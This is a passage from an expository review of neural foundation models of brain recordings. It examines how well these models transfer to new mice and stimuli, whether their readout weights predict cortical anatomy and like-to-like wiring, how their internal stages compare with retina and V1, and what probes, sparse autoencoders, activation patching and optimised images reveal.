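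Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by 2.3 per cent, and removing the modulation module by 2.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the amount of training data. *Author Correction* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2026) clarifies that the model averages the predictions of four parallel versions of the modulation, core and readout modules. The correction did not change the results.

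### New mice and new kinds of stimulus

Wang and colleagues trained the core of their model on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from about 66,000 neurons, then froze it and transferred it to four new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete model on each new mouse separately. With the frozen core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough to reach a median normalised correlation of 0.65, which corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variance that the stimulus could explain. The separate models needed more than an hour of data to reach the same correlation.

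They also tested the models on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. None of these had appeared in training. With 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, the frozen-core models scored above 0.55 on the striped patches, while the separate models again needed more than an hour.

In another experiment with three mice, Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's preferred orientation in the animal with that of its counterpart in the model. The median difference was 4 degrees among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference and 7 degrees among the top 43 per cent.

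The model passes the first test more clearly than the spike models did with new behaviours, because moving dots and striped patches look very different from natural video. However, the result covers only new stimuli, since the mice were head-fixed in front of a screen throughout and had no task to perform.

### Reading anatomy from the readout weights

The anatomical comparison uses the MICrONS dataset, which Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Researchers first used calcium imaging to record more than 70,000 excitatory neurons in about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's cortex, covering parts of the primary visual cortex (V1) and three neighbouring higher visual areas. They then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

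Wang and colleagues fitted readouts to this mouse with the core frozen. The fitted positions reproduced the known map of the visual field on the cortex, including its reversal at the border of V1. They also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict anatomical labels from each neuron's 512 feature weights. The classifier identified a neuron's visual area with a balanced accuracy (the percentage correct within each class, averaged over the classes) of 68 per cent, against 25 per cent for chance. For 11 anatomically defined types of excitatory cell, it reached 32 per cent, against 9 per cent for chance.

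The cell-type result is less impressive than the comparison with chance suggests. The types are named after cortical layers, with three in layer 2, two in layer 3, three in layer 4 and three in layer 5. Someone who knew only a neuron's layer and guessed among that layer's types would score 4/11, or 36 per cent. The 32 per cent score could therefore be reached even if the weights reflected only roughly how deep a neuron lies.

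The model's weights for a neuron could predict its cell type without reflecting how it responds to video, because the quality of calcium imaging changes with depth. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem and compared a classifier that used imaging depth alone with one that used both depth and the weights. Adding the weights significantly improved the fit (P < 10⁻⁹), so they do add something. But the test used the same 16,561 neurons for fitting and evaluation, and a P value does not show how much the weights add. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy on neurons held out from training would show that.

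Wang and colleagues report no similar control for visual area, but signal quality is a less likely explanation there because their models predicted V1 and the higher areas about equally well in other mice. The weights also seem to describe something stable about each neuron. Some neurons appeared in more than one scan, and the weights for the same neuron in different scans resembled each other more than they resembled the weights of nearby neurons.

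Wang and colleagues also report that, for pyramidal cells in layer 4, the weights predict detailed features of the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Visual area may confound this result. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) found in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* that layer 4 of V1 contains more neurons without a tuft of branches at the top than layer 4 of the higher areas. Weights that reveal a neuron's area would therefore also predict something about its tuft. The most informative comparison is between layer 4 neurons within a single area.

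### Whether the cell types are real categories

A classifier's errors matter less if the boundaries between cell types are partly arbitrary. Weis and colleagues examined the shapes of 32,571 excitatory neurons from MICrONS. Without using type labels, they trained a network to describe each neuron's dendritic tree with 32 numbers, so that slightly altered copies of the same tree got similar descriptions. They then looked for clusters in the descriptions.

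Weis and colleagues judged the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much two clusterings agree about which neurons belong together. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement. If there were 20 distinct types, agreement between repeated clusterings should peak at 20 clusters, but they found no peak at any number. At 20 clusters the index was 0.63, about the same as for artificial data with 20 heavily overlapping clusters. They conclude that the neurons' shapes vary continuously, apart from some groups in layers 5 and 6.

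Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, asked the same question about readout weights. They used models that predict responses to images and have the same kind of readout, with a position and a list of weights for each neuron. After some ordinary training, they added a second loss that pulls the weights into clusters. For each neuron i and cluster j, the program computes the probability qᵢⱼ that the neuron belongs to the cluster, and from these probabilities it computes a sharper target:

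pᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ² / fⱼ) / Σₖ (qᵢₖ² / fₖ)

where fⱼ is the sum of the probabilities for cluster j over all neurons. With two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of 0.94 and 0.06. Training moves the weights so that the probabilities approach the targets. A strong enough pull will produce clusters in any data, so Nellen and colleagues checked whether separate training runs found the same ones and whether the model still predicted responses well.

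Nellen and colleagues first tried the method on the retina, where distinct cell types are well established. In a marmoset retina with 145 labelled cells of four types, the index was 0.96 and the clusters matched the known types almost perfectly. In V1 of seven mice, the method roughly doubled the agreement between runs compared with ordinary clustering, but agreement again did not peak at any number of clusters between 5 and 60. When they increased the pull, the clusters looked neater in plots of the weights, but predictions got worse and agreement stopped improving. Their results suggest that excitatory neurons in mouse V1 form a functional continuum with some reproducible local structure.

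If both shape and function vary continuously, an accuracy of 32 per cent on 11 types is hard to interpret, because confusing two neighbouring types in layer 2 may not be a real error. A better test would be to predict continuous properties, such as the width of the dendritic tree, for neurons at the same depth.

Other brain-recording models have also learned some anatomy without anatomical labels. In NEDS, the spike model trained with masked behaviour, a neuron's embedding predicts its brain region. POYO+ learned to decode what mice were seeing from calcium recordings of six visual areas, and its internal representations separated the areas and several genetically defined cell types. But each of those recordings covered one area and one genetic line, so anything that differed between sessions could have produced the separation. CalM's session embeddings have the same weakness. The POCO comparison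 avoids it because it was made within sessions.

### Separating what a neuron responds to from where

Evidence about connections is more valuable than evidence about cell types because connections are part of the mechanism. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the model to study synapses in the MICrONS mouse. Earlier studies, mostly of small volumes within V1, had shown that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, which is called "like-to-like" wiring. Ding and colleagues asked whether this pattern holds across layers and areas, and which kind of similarity matters.

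They measured similarity between neurons in three ways. Signal correlation is the correlation between two neurons' predicted responses to 250 new video clips. Feature similarity is the cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which compares what the neurons respond to. The distance between their readout positions compares where in the visual field they respond.

In the anatomical data, human proofreaders corrected and extended the axons of 148 neurons. An axon carries a neuron's output and can form a synapse only where it passes close to another neuron's dendrite, so Ding and colleagues measured the length of dendrite within 5 micrometres of each axon. Within V1, they found only about one synapse per millimetre of nearby dendrite, so most places where an axon passes close to a dendrite have no synapse.

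This measurement let them separate two questions. One is whether axons tend to run close to the dendrites of similar neurons. The other is whether similar neurons form more synapses for the same length of shared path. For the second question they fitted a model of the form

log(expected synapses) = β₀ + β₁ × similarity + log(shared path length)

with further terms for the areas involved and for each axon's own baseline. A positive β₁ means that similarity predicts synapses beyond what the routes of the axons and dendrites explain.

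| Kind of similarity | Longer shared path | More synapses per millimetre | Larger synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the visual field | Yes | No | No |

Axons tend to run near the dendrites of neurons that respond to similar features and to nearby parts of the visual field. Once an axon and a dendrite are close, similarity in features predicts whether they form a synapse, but similarity in location does not. For some connections involving V1, neurons that responded to nearby locations formed slightly fewer synapses than expected from the length over which their axons and dendrites ran close together. Neurons that responded to similar features connected preferentially within V1, within the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them.

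Ding and colleagues also found that, in three of the four kinds of projection, the targets of a single axon were more similar to one another than the pairwise rule predicts. They derived the prediction from a simulation in which each synapse depended only on the similarity between the axon's neuron and its target.

### Whether simpler measurements would show the same

Finding the basic rule doesn't require a neural network. When Ding and colleagues replaced the model's signal correlations with correlations measured directly from the mouse's recorded responses, they again found like-to-like wiring, both in axon routes and in synapse formation. The relationships with synapse size and number also held.

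The model did improve the measurement of correlations between neurons. The MICrONS mouse saw only six ten-second clips repeatedly, ten times each, which was too few to measure correlations precisely across thousands of neurons. In three other mice, Ding and colleagues used correlations measured from 30 repeated clips as a benchmark. The model's correlations matched this benchmark better than correlations measured directly from six clips did. In the MICrONS mouse, the model's similarity measures also predicted connections between neurons better than the direct measurements did.

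Orientation preference, the classic way to describe neurons in V1, predicted connections less well than feature weights did, even for neurons with a clear preference. Connected neurons in V1 had more similar orientation preferences than unconnected ones overall, but Ding and colleagues found no significant effect within layers 2 and 3, where earlier studies had reported one. They think this is because of a local bias in this part of the cortex, where even unconnected neurons prefer similar orientations.

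The separation of features from position is harder to reproduce with simpler methods. The standard method flashes dots across the screen to find the position each neuron responds to. In separate mice, almost an hour of this gave usable estimates for only 44 per cent of neurons. Ding and colleagues repeated their main analyses with positions found by showing the dots to the model, and the results held, but those positions still depend on the model.

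Wang and colleagues built the separation into the readout before training, so a much smaller encoding model with the same readout might show the same pattern. Comparing the two models on the same synapses would show how much the large shared core contributes. On the present evidence, the core made a known relationship easier to measure, and the readout let them divide it into two parts.

### What the wiring rule does not explain

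The result is still new knowledge. Wang and colleagues gave the model no anatomical data, so the match with the electron microscope images could have failed. The finding about position is also specific enough that anyone building a circuit model of this part of the cortex can now reject wiring in which nearby axons and dendrites connect at random, as well as wiring that favours connections between neurons responding to the same place over connections between neurons responding to the same features.

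But the rule describes averages, and the effects can be very small. Across 6,608 connected pairs, signal correlation correlated with synapse size at only 0.032, which explains about 0.1 per cent of the variance. All the wiring data also come from one mouse. In the median fully proofread axon, 43 per cent of the branch endings inside the volume were points where the proofreaders could trace the branch no further. Ding and colleagues point out that some of their "unconnected" pairs therefore probably do connect, so the true effect may be larger.

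Response similarity also can't show the direction of a synapse, because it is the same from neuron A to neuron B as from B to A. Nor does it show whether A and B connect because they respond alike, or respond alike because one drives the other. Ding and colleagues suggest that synapses between neurons that are active together grow stronger, which is plausible, but a single anatomical snapshot cannot confirm it. The recordings include only excitatory cells, so the rule doesn't cover inhibition.

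Feature similarity also depends partly on how training happened to scale the features, because of the same ambiguity that made networks 1 and 2 indistinguishable. Suppose the core has two features, neuron A has weights (1, 0) and neuron B has weights (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71. If the second feature is divided by 3 throughout the core and its weights are multiplied by 3, every prediction stays the same, but B's weights become (1, 3) and the similarity falls to 0.32. Signal correlations don't have this problem because they use only the model's outputs, so their support for the same general rule is reassuring. However, they can't replace feature weights in the comparison with position, because they depend on both feature weights and position.

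Serre and Pavlick write that such correspondences "fall short of revealing the circuit mechanisms by which cortex computes". Ding and colleagues offer some evidence about what like-to-like wiring might do. They trained an artificial recurrent network with 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits, and like-to-like connections emerged. Removing these connections reduced accuracy more than removing randomly chosen ones. This shows that such wiring can help a network classify images, but not that the mouse's cortex uses it in the same way.

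A small calculation shows how much the rule leaves undecided. Take two similar neurons that are equally active, each of which keeps half its activity x at every step, receives an input of 1 and excites the other with weight w:

x → 0.5x + wx + 1

Without a connection, activity settles at 2. A connection of w = 0.1 raises it slightly, to 2.5, and w = 0.4 amplifies it strongly, to 10. With w = 0.5, the pair would hold its activity indefinitely after the input stopped, so it could act as a memory. If unrecorded inhibitory cells subtracted 0.4x from the version with w = 0.4, activity would settle at 2 again, as if the two neurons had no connection. All the connected versions are consistent with the like-to-like rule, and choosing between them requires knowing how strong the synapses are and how the inhibitory cells are wired.

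## What is inside the trained networks

The like-to-like rule came from the visual cortex model's predicted responses and readout weights, so it doesn't depend on how the earlier stages turn video into features. The third test is whether those stages process video as the mouse's eye and cortex do. Researchers can record every unit of a trained network while showing it any video, so the test is limited mainly by how much they know about the mouse.

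### The visual cortex model, stage by stage

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined Wang and colleagues' model much as a physiologist would examine an animal. They showed it 88 short films in which stripes, dots or lines drifted in one of eight directions, and recorded the responses of 2,000 units at each of several stages. They compared these responses with existing recordings from mouse retina and V1 made with the same kinds of film. They plotted the responses in three ways.

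Each point in a decoding manifold represents a film. Averaging each unit's activity over the film gives 2,000 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to three coordinates. If films of the same pattern lie close together, the activity identifies which pattern was on the screen. Retina and V1 both gave clear clusters.

In an encoding manifold, each point is a unit, and two units lie close together if they respond to the same patterns with the same time course. Retinal cells form separate clusters that match known cell types. V1 cells form a continuous sheet, consistent with the continuum Nellen and colleagues found in readout weights.

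A decoding trajectory is the curve that the whole population's activity traces over time during one film. In retina and V1, the curves for one pattern run together in a bundle. Bertram and colleagues call this property tubularity and measure it with two scores, both of which are low when the bundles are tidy. The tube radius is how far the curves stray from the middle of their bundle, relative to its length. The crossings score rises when curves pass close to one another in different directions.

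The table adds two measurements. Accuracy is how often a simple classifier picked the right pattern out of 11 by finding the three films with the most similar activity. Similarity is the average of four standard measures of how well a stage matches the brain.

| | Accuracy | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 | Tube radius | Crossings (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina | – | – | – | 0.07 | 13 |
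| Mouse V1 | – | – | – | 0.14 | 41 |
| Model: first encoder layer | 41% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 287 |
| Model: late encoder | 61% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| Model: recurrent stage | 73% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Model: readout features | 63% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Model: output | 67% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 3.5 |

The recurrent stage came closest to V1. It separated the patterns best, its units were selective for particular directions or orientations, and its bundles were about as tight as those in V1. The similarity score of 0.53 is harder to interpret. Two of the four measures behind it first fit a linear map between model and brain, so they would treat networks 1 and 2 as identical. The measure that compares how activity develops over time scored the first encoder layer (0.91) above the recurrent stage (0.88), probably because drifting stripes repeat, producing orderly loops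 in any layer that follows the picture. The remaining measure compares which films evoke similar activity, without fitting a map. The recurrent stage scored 0.46 on it and no encoder layer scored above 0.10, which supports the ranking. Comparing one mouse's V1 with another's would show how high a good model could score, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

V1 had about 150 times as many crossings as the recurrent stage. Bertram and colleagues suggest that real cortex has more complex dynamics, but noise in the recordings could also make curves cross. They doubt that noise is the whole explanation, because the curves were orderly early in each film and crossed mainly near the end, as activity settled. But noise should matter most then, because it largely determines the direction of a curve that has almost stopped moving. Adding realistic noise to the model's activity and counting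 the crossings again would help show how much of the difference noise explains.

In the encoder, Bertram and colleagues found a group of units that responded strongly to every pattern in every direction. The retina has no such cells. Cortex has some weakly selective cells, but these are inhibitory and blend with the others instead of forming a separate group. The group in the encoder was an artefact of padding. A convolutional filter at the edge of a picture reaches past the edge, so the program pads the picture with artificial values, and units near the border respond to them. The group disappeared when the researchers sampled only from the middle of each layer, as Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues had already reported in *Manifolds and Modules* (2025). They kept these units in the analysis because the units are part of how the network normally runs. But the same artefact appears in an unrelated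 convolutional model of visual cortex, whose later stages largely filter it out, so it is weak evidence of what the network learned from mice.

The encoder also fails to reproduce how retinal activity changes over time. Without the edge units, activity in the late encoder hardly changes once a film has started, although its filters can reach back up to 12 frames. In the retina, activity develops differently for each pattern. The model therefore tracks change over time almost entirely in its recurrent stage, while the mouse starts doing so in the eye. This is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues trained the model by comparing only its final output with recorded neurons, and those neurons were in the cortex.

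The features that feed the readout looked least like biology. Their encoding manifold broke into isolated clusters, and nearly every cluster consisted of units from a single feature map, which applies the same filter at different positions. Units within a map behaved almost identically, whereas real cells of one type vary. Some of this uniformity follows from the design, since the same filter should respond similarly everywhere to a pattern that fills the screen. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the model achieves its accuracy by combining many specialised features, not by a biologically plausible mechanism.

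At the output, where the readout mixes these features into predictions for individual neurons, the manifold became smooth, as in V1. Yet many of the predicted responses were brief bursts that V1 neurons did not show. It is unclear how much of this mismatch in the predictions comes from the model, because the V1 recordings came from different mice, which sat 25 centimetres from the screen rather than 15 centimetres as in the model's training data. Bertram and colleagues compensated for the difference in distance by shrinking the films to the size at which the network distinguished them best.

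### Equal scores, different contents

A study of one network cannot show whether its internal organisation results from predicting well or from its design. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight models that differed only in the visual encoder, the part that processes each frame. One encoder was a small convolutional network built for mouse V1, and the other seven were standard image-recognition designs, such as ResNet and SqueezeNet. All eight models predicted V1 activity from the preceding five frames of video, using the same recurrent network, the same Poisson loss and the same recordings from three freely moving mice.

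Lima and colleagues then froze the models and trained linear classifiers, called probes, on their internal activity. One probe was trained to sort striped images into eight orientations, another to detect a faint flashed target, and a third to identify the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. None of these tasks was used to train the models.

Probes generally performed better on models that predicted neurons better. Across the eight models, the correlation between prediction score and probe performance was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, but the motion correlation was not statistically significant. The internal activity of the better predictors was also spread over more dimensions. Lima and colleagues ranked the principal components of each model's activity by variance and fitted a curve in which the variance of component k is proportional to k^(−α).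 With α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2, a hundredth. Earlier work had found α close to 1 in mouse V1. All the models had higher values than that, but the better predictors were closer to it (r = −0.81).

Two of the models show the limits of this trend. The small convolutional network scored 0.527 on neural prediction and SqueezeNet scored 0.533, a negligible difference. They were also equally good at contrast and motion. But the orientation probe's accuracy was 0.776 on the small network and only 0.614 on SqueezeNet. Choosing between them by prediction score would favor SqueezeNet, even though orientation, the most studied property of V1 neurons, is harder to read from it.

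The evidence for this gap is good but not conclusive. Each figure averages three training runs, and SqueezeNet's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.09. That variation is interesting because the runs differed only in their random seed. A low probe score also doesn't mean that the information is missing, since SqueezeNet could encode orientation in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

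Eight architectures are too few to establish the general trend. A correlation of 0.79 from eight points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.96. The correlations also depend heavily on ShuffleNet, which was the worst at prediction and among the worst on every probe. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published averages fall to 0.71 for contrast and 0.68 for orientation, and neither is significant with seven models. Lima and colleagues describe their correlations as descriptive trends within one family of models. The results cannot show whether transformers would follow the same trend, or whether making a given model predict better would change what it represents. The counterexample needs much less evidence, since one well-established pair of models is enough to show that models that predict equally well can represent different things.

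### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A linear probe can also find information that a network doesn't use in its predictions. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) measured how often this happens in three models of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. It used 63 features that clinicians and researchers traditionally compute from EEG, such as the strength of a particular rhythm, and five clinical tasks, such as identifying sleep stages, which gave 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

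In 89.6 per cent of the combinations, a linear probe could read the feature from the model's activations. The researchers then erased the feature by removing the directions in the activations that varied with it, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. In 68.6 per cent of the combinations, this lowered performance on the task reliably and by more than removing random directions did. In another 21.1 per cent, a probe could read the feature, but erasing it did not meet both criteria.

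The share of features in use may be overstated because many of the 63 features overlap, so erasing one also removes part of others. The erased directions also tend to carry more activity than random ones, so removing them disturbs the network more. Still, about a quarter of the readable features had no demonstrable role. Lima and colleagues did not erase anything, so it is unknown whether their models use orientation to predict neurons.

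### Sparse autoencoders inside POYO+

Probes can find only the variables that a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a small network that tries to separate the different things that a set of activations represents at once. It rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from z:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)),  x̂ = W₂z + b

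TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring the rebuilt list x̂ close to x. Because only a few entries can be nonzero for each input, individual entries tend to specialise, and researchers try to work out what each one stands for.

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, placed a sparse autoencoder between the last attention layer and the linear output layer of POYO+, a relative of the spike models that uses calcium recordings to decode what mice were seeing. The autoencoder expanded 64 activations into 192 entries, and the best version kept 20 of them at a time. It reconstructed the original activations with an R squared of 0.885. Using the reconstructions in place of the originals lowered accuracy at decoding the direction of drifting stripes from about 45 per cent to just over 40 per cent, where chance is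 12.5 per cent.

The stripes came in 40 combinations of direction and flicker rate. A typical entry was active for 40 per cent of these, compared with 90 per cent for a typical activation in the original network. The entries were therefore more selective, although 16 combinations is still a broad range. Some groups of entries were associated with a single direction. Others were associated with one of two genetically defined types of inhibitory cell, SST and VIP, although none of the decoding tasks involved identifying cell types.

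When Freeman and colleagues set the entries for 0-degree stripes to zero, decoding of that direction became much worse and decoding of the others barely changed. But only one linear step separates these entries from the prediction, and the team had labelled them by the direction the model predicted, not the direction on the screen. An entry labelled "0 degrees" was therefore one that was active when POYO+ predicted 0 degrees, so removing it was likely to damage that prediction. The experiment shows how the last layer produces its output, but not how the earlier layers extract direction from the activity of neurons.

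The result for cell types is weaker. Removing the entries associated with SST cells lowered accuracy at identifying SST recordings from 73 to 56 per cent and left accuracy for VIP recordings unchanged. But Freeman and colleagues measured this accuracy with a separate classifier that they trained on the entries, and they chose which entries to remove by the weights that such a classifier gave them. The result therefore shows which entries carry information about cell type, but not whether POYO+ uses it. Freeman and colleagues note that some entries mixed information about both types, which is why the classifier could still identify some SST recordings after the SST entries were removed.

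Entries can also be misnamed. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, tested the common method of removing a property from the input to see which entries change. They trained sparse autoencoders at three depths of two EEG foundation models and one image model, using three datasets, for 27 combinations. Removing the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second) from the recordings changed the entries' activity 7.33 times as much, on average, as removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles per second. This looks like strong evidence that the networks have features for alpha.

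However, alpha is much stronger than the faster rhythm, so removing it changes the recording much more. Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each trial until both edits changed the recording by the same amount. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and in eight of the 27 combinations it no longer exceeded 1, so most of the apparent preference had come from the size of the edit. On unedited recordings, the entries that had seemed most responsive to alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with its strength, so they were not simple alpha detectors. They followed alpha somewhat more closely than comparable entries did, but some rose and others fell as alpha grew stronger.

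### Swapping activity inside a speech decoder

Researchers can also replace a network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input, a method called activation patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applies this method to a decoder that turns recordings from electrodes inside the brain into a spectrogram, a chart of the frequencies in a sound over time. The decoder is a small network with a convolutional layer followed by recurrent layers, not a foundation model. The recordings came from one person, who spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them.

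Maghsoudi and Mishra fed the decoder imagined sentences but replaced all the activations in one layer with those from the same sentences spoken aloud. The correlation between the decoded and true spectrograms rose from 0.73 to 0.95. When they inserted activations from imagined speech into runs on spoken sentences, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.18. They conclude that imagined speech is harder to decode mainly because of how the decoder organises information rather than the quality of the input signal.

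That conclusion doesn't follow from these swaps. Once a whole layer's activations are replaced with those from the spoken recording, later layers no longer depend on the imagined one, so the decoder gives the same output as if the spoken recording were its input. The swap should therefore have reproduced the decoder's ordinary score for spoken sentences, 0.75. It scored 0.95 instead, which suggests that the two scores come from different sentences or differently trained versions of the decoder.

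Partial swaps are more informative because the result depends on which activations the researchers transfer. Maghsoudi and Mishra identified 16 of the 64 convolutional channels as especially important. They took those 16 from the matching spoken sentence and filled the other 48 with activity from unrelated spoken sentences. The correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.56 when they kept a random block of 16 instead, so the chosen channels carry more of what distinguishes one sentence from another. When they transferred activations from imagined to spoken speech, the chosen channels and the random ones both gave 0.575.

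No individual unit had a large effect, and the unit whose replacement helped most varied from sentence to sentence. Across 200 sentences, between 69 and 129 different units ranked first, depending on the layer and the kinds of speech involved. Maghsoudi and Mishra describe the transfer as passing through compact parts of the network. A group of channels matters more than the rest, but nobody has worked out what those channels compute or how later layers use them, which a circuit explanation would require. Even a complete circuit would explain only the decoder, not the speaker's brain. Maghsoudi and Mishra warn that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's internal patterns reflect how the brain works.

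### Whether a useful model has to match inside

A model can be useful without copying biology stage by stage. A paralysed person who controls a cursor needs an accurate, stable decoder, whether or not it computes as the cortex does. In basic science, Ding and colleagues checked the like-to-like rule against real synapses, so an encoder that differs from a retina doesn't undermine the rule.

Bertram and colleagues accept that a model can predict accurately without biological fidelity, but they argue that a digital twin, a fitted model that stands in for particular neurons, needs "enough internal alignment to support mechanistic and interventional inference". How much alignment is needed depends on the question. A researcher can use the model's output alone to predict how V1 responds to a new film, but predicting what happens to V1 when a drug blocks one type of retinal cell requires a part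 of the model that corresponds to those cells. The encoder has no such part.

Comparing the stages can also show what to change in the model. Bertram and colleagues propose adding recurrent connections to the early encoder to imitate the amacrine cells that link neighbouring pathways in the retina. They also propose restricting the readout to fewer, more mixed features. Comparing output scores alone could not have suggested either change, because the scores don't show which stage is at fault.

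Bertram and colleagues haven't trained a model with these changes, and greater fidelity may reduce prediction accuracy. Lima and colleagues cite earlier work on digital twins of mouse visual cortex, in which making the predicted population activity more like that of V1 required extra constraints and made predictions less accurate. If the redesigned encoder had the same effect, a benchmark that ranks models by prediction accuracy would place the more faithful model lower. Its advantage would show only in experiments that change part of the visual system and compare the result with that of the same change in the model.

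## Whether the models predict the effects of experiments

The fourth test is whether a change to the model has the same effect as the corresponding change in the brain. Experimenters can show the animal a new stimulus, or they can directly excite or silence its neurons. The models have done well with new stimuli, but researchers have hardly tested them on direct changes to neurons.

A model that predicts responses to new stimuli won't necessarily predict the effects of silencing a neuron. An encoding model learns from pairs of stimulus and response, so a new picture is just another input of the kind it already takes, whereas silencing a neuron changes the circuit between input and output. For example, the visual cortex model of Wang and colleagues predicts responses to new types of stimulus, but it has no connections between recorded neurons, so setting one neuron to zero doesn't change its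 predictions for the others.

Models that predict neurons from other neurons do predict the effect of stimulating a neuron, but the prediction can be wrong. In the earlier example, two unconnected neurons both follow an animal's running speed, and the best linear forecast of neuron 1 is 0.3 times its own latest value plus 0.3 times neuron 2's. Raising neuron 2 by one unit in the model therefore raises the forecast for neuron 1 by 0.3, but stimulating the real neuron 2 would not affect neuron 1.

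### Designing an image for one neuron

In the most developed experiment with stimuli, researchers use a digital twin to design an image and then test it on the animal. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) did this over two days in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded V1 neurons with calcium imaging. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On held-out photographs, the median normalised correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons.

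The same night, they computed the image that should excite each chosen neuron most. A program of this kind starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the predicted response:

x → x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, f is the model's predicted response and η is a small step size. The program also limits the contrast, because raising the contrast alone could increase many of the predicted responses. If a neuron multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the procedure would produce a picture of the weights. Real neurons are more complicated, so the resulting image can be surprising. On the second day, the researchers showed the images to the same neurons and compared the responses with the predictions.

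Two groups introduced this method in 2019. Walker and colleagues used it in mouse V1 and called it an inception loop. Many of the images that excited these neurons most had patterns that are common in natural scenes and more complex than the small striped patches textbooks say V1 neurons prefer. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo worked with macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. Their images produced more activity at the recorded sites than natural images had.

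This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs. The optimiser searches a vast range of possible images for one with a high predicted response, so it tends to find images for which the model overestimates the neuron's response. If the neuron still responds strongly, the model is probably right about what drives it.

### Finding what a neuron ignores

To find out which changes to its best image a neuron tolerates, Ding, Tran and colleagues computed 20 images per neuron. The images differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each was still predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the response to the best image. They tested these images on 500 neurons in eight mice, and chose the neurons mainly because their images varied a lot. On average, the images produced 75 per cent of the response to the best image.

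The shortfall from 85 per cent is statistically significant, and optimising images for variety would probably favour those whose responses the model overestimates. The predictions were still good, and the controls show that the model had identified the particular changes that the neurons tolerate. The researchers made other images that were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the 20. Those that differed from it in random directions produced only 55 per cent of the response to the 20 images, and similar natural patches produced 63 per cent.

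For many neurons, the 20 images shared a structure. The neuron needed a fixed pattern in one part of its visual field but responded to any crop from a particular texture in the other. Ding, Tran and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building new images with this structure, which produced 86 per cent of the response to the original 20. Images made by treating the whole field as texture produced only 31 per cent, and those with random natural patches in place of the fixed pattern produced 55 per cent.

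This structure would have been hard to find without a model. When the researchers used the model to search 41 million natural image patches, only 0.006 per cent reached the 85 per cent level for a given neuron. An experimenter showing photographs to a mouse for an hour or two would rarely have come across such a patch. The finding is a clear case of a predictive model leading to new knowledge that an experiment then confirmed.

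Ding, Tran and colleagues then connected this tolerance to anatomy, using the model of Wang and colleagues for the MICrONS mouse. In the upper layers of V1, neurons receiving a synapse tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons sending it. Unlike the like-to-like rule, this pattern has a direction, as expected if the cortex builds tolerance in stages. But it is a correlation in one mouse, and the tolerance scores come from a model. In three other mice, the researchers compared such scores with scores from models fitted directly to responses to photographs. The correlation was 0.46 for the variety of a neuron's images and 0.66 for its bipartite structure, so the scores for individual neurons are rough.

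The success with images also doesn't show that the model works like the cortex internally. Ding, Tran and colleagues used a core of only three convolutional layers, and a different architecture produced similar images. This agreement strengthens the claim about the neurons, because the images don't depend on one model's quirks. But it also means that researchers couldn't determine which architecture is closer to the brain by showing these images to a mouse.

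### Stimuli on which rival models disagree

Researchers can instead design images that the models disagree about. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia University, explains this in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he and colleagues published in August 2026. If people and models recognise ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, the digits don't help researchers choose between the models. So the researchers use an optimiser to create an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte calls such images controversial stimuli.

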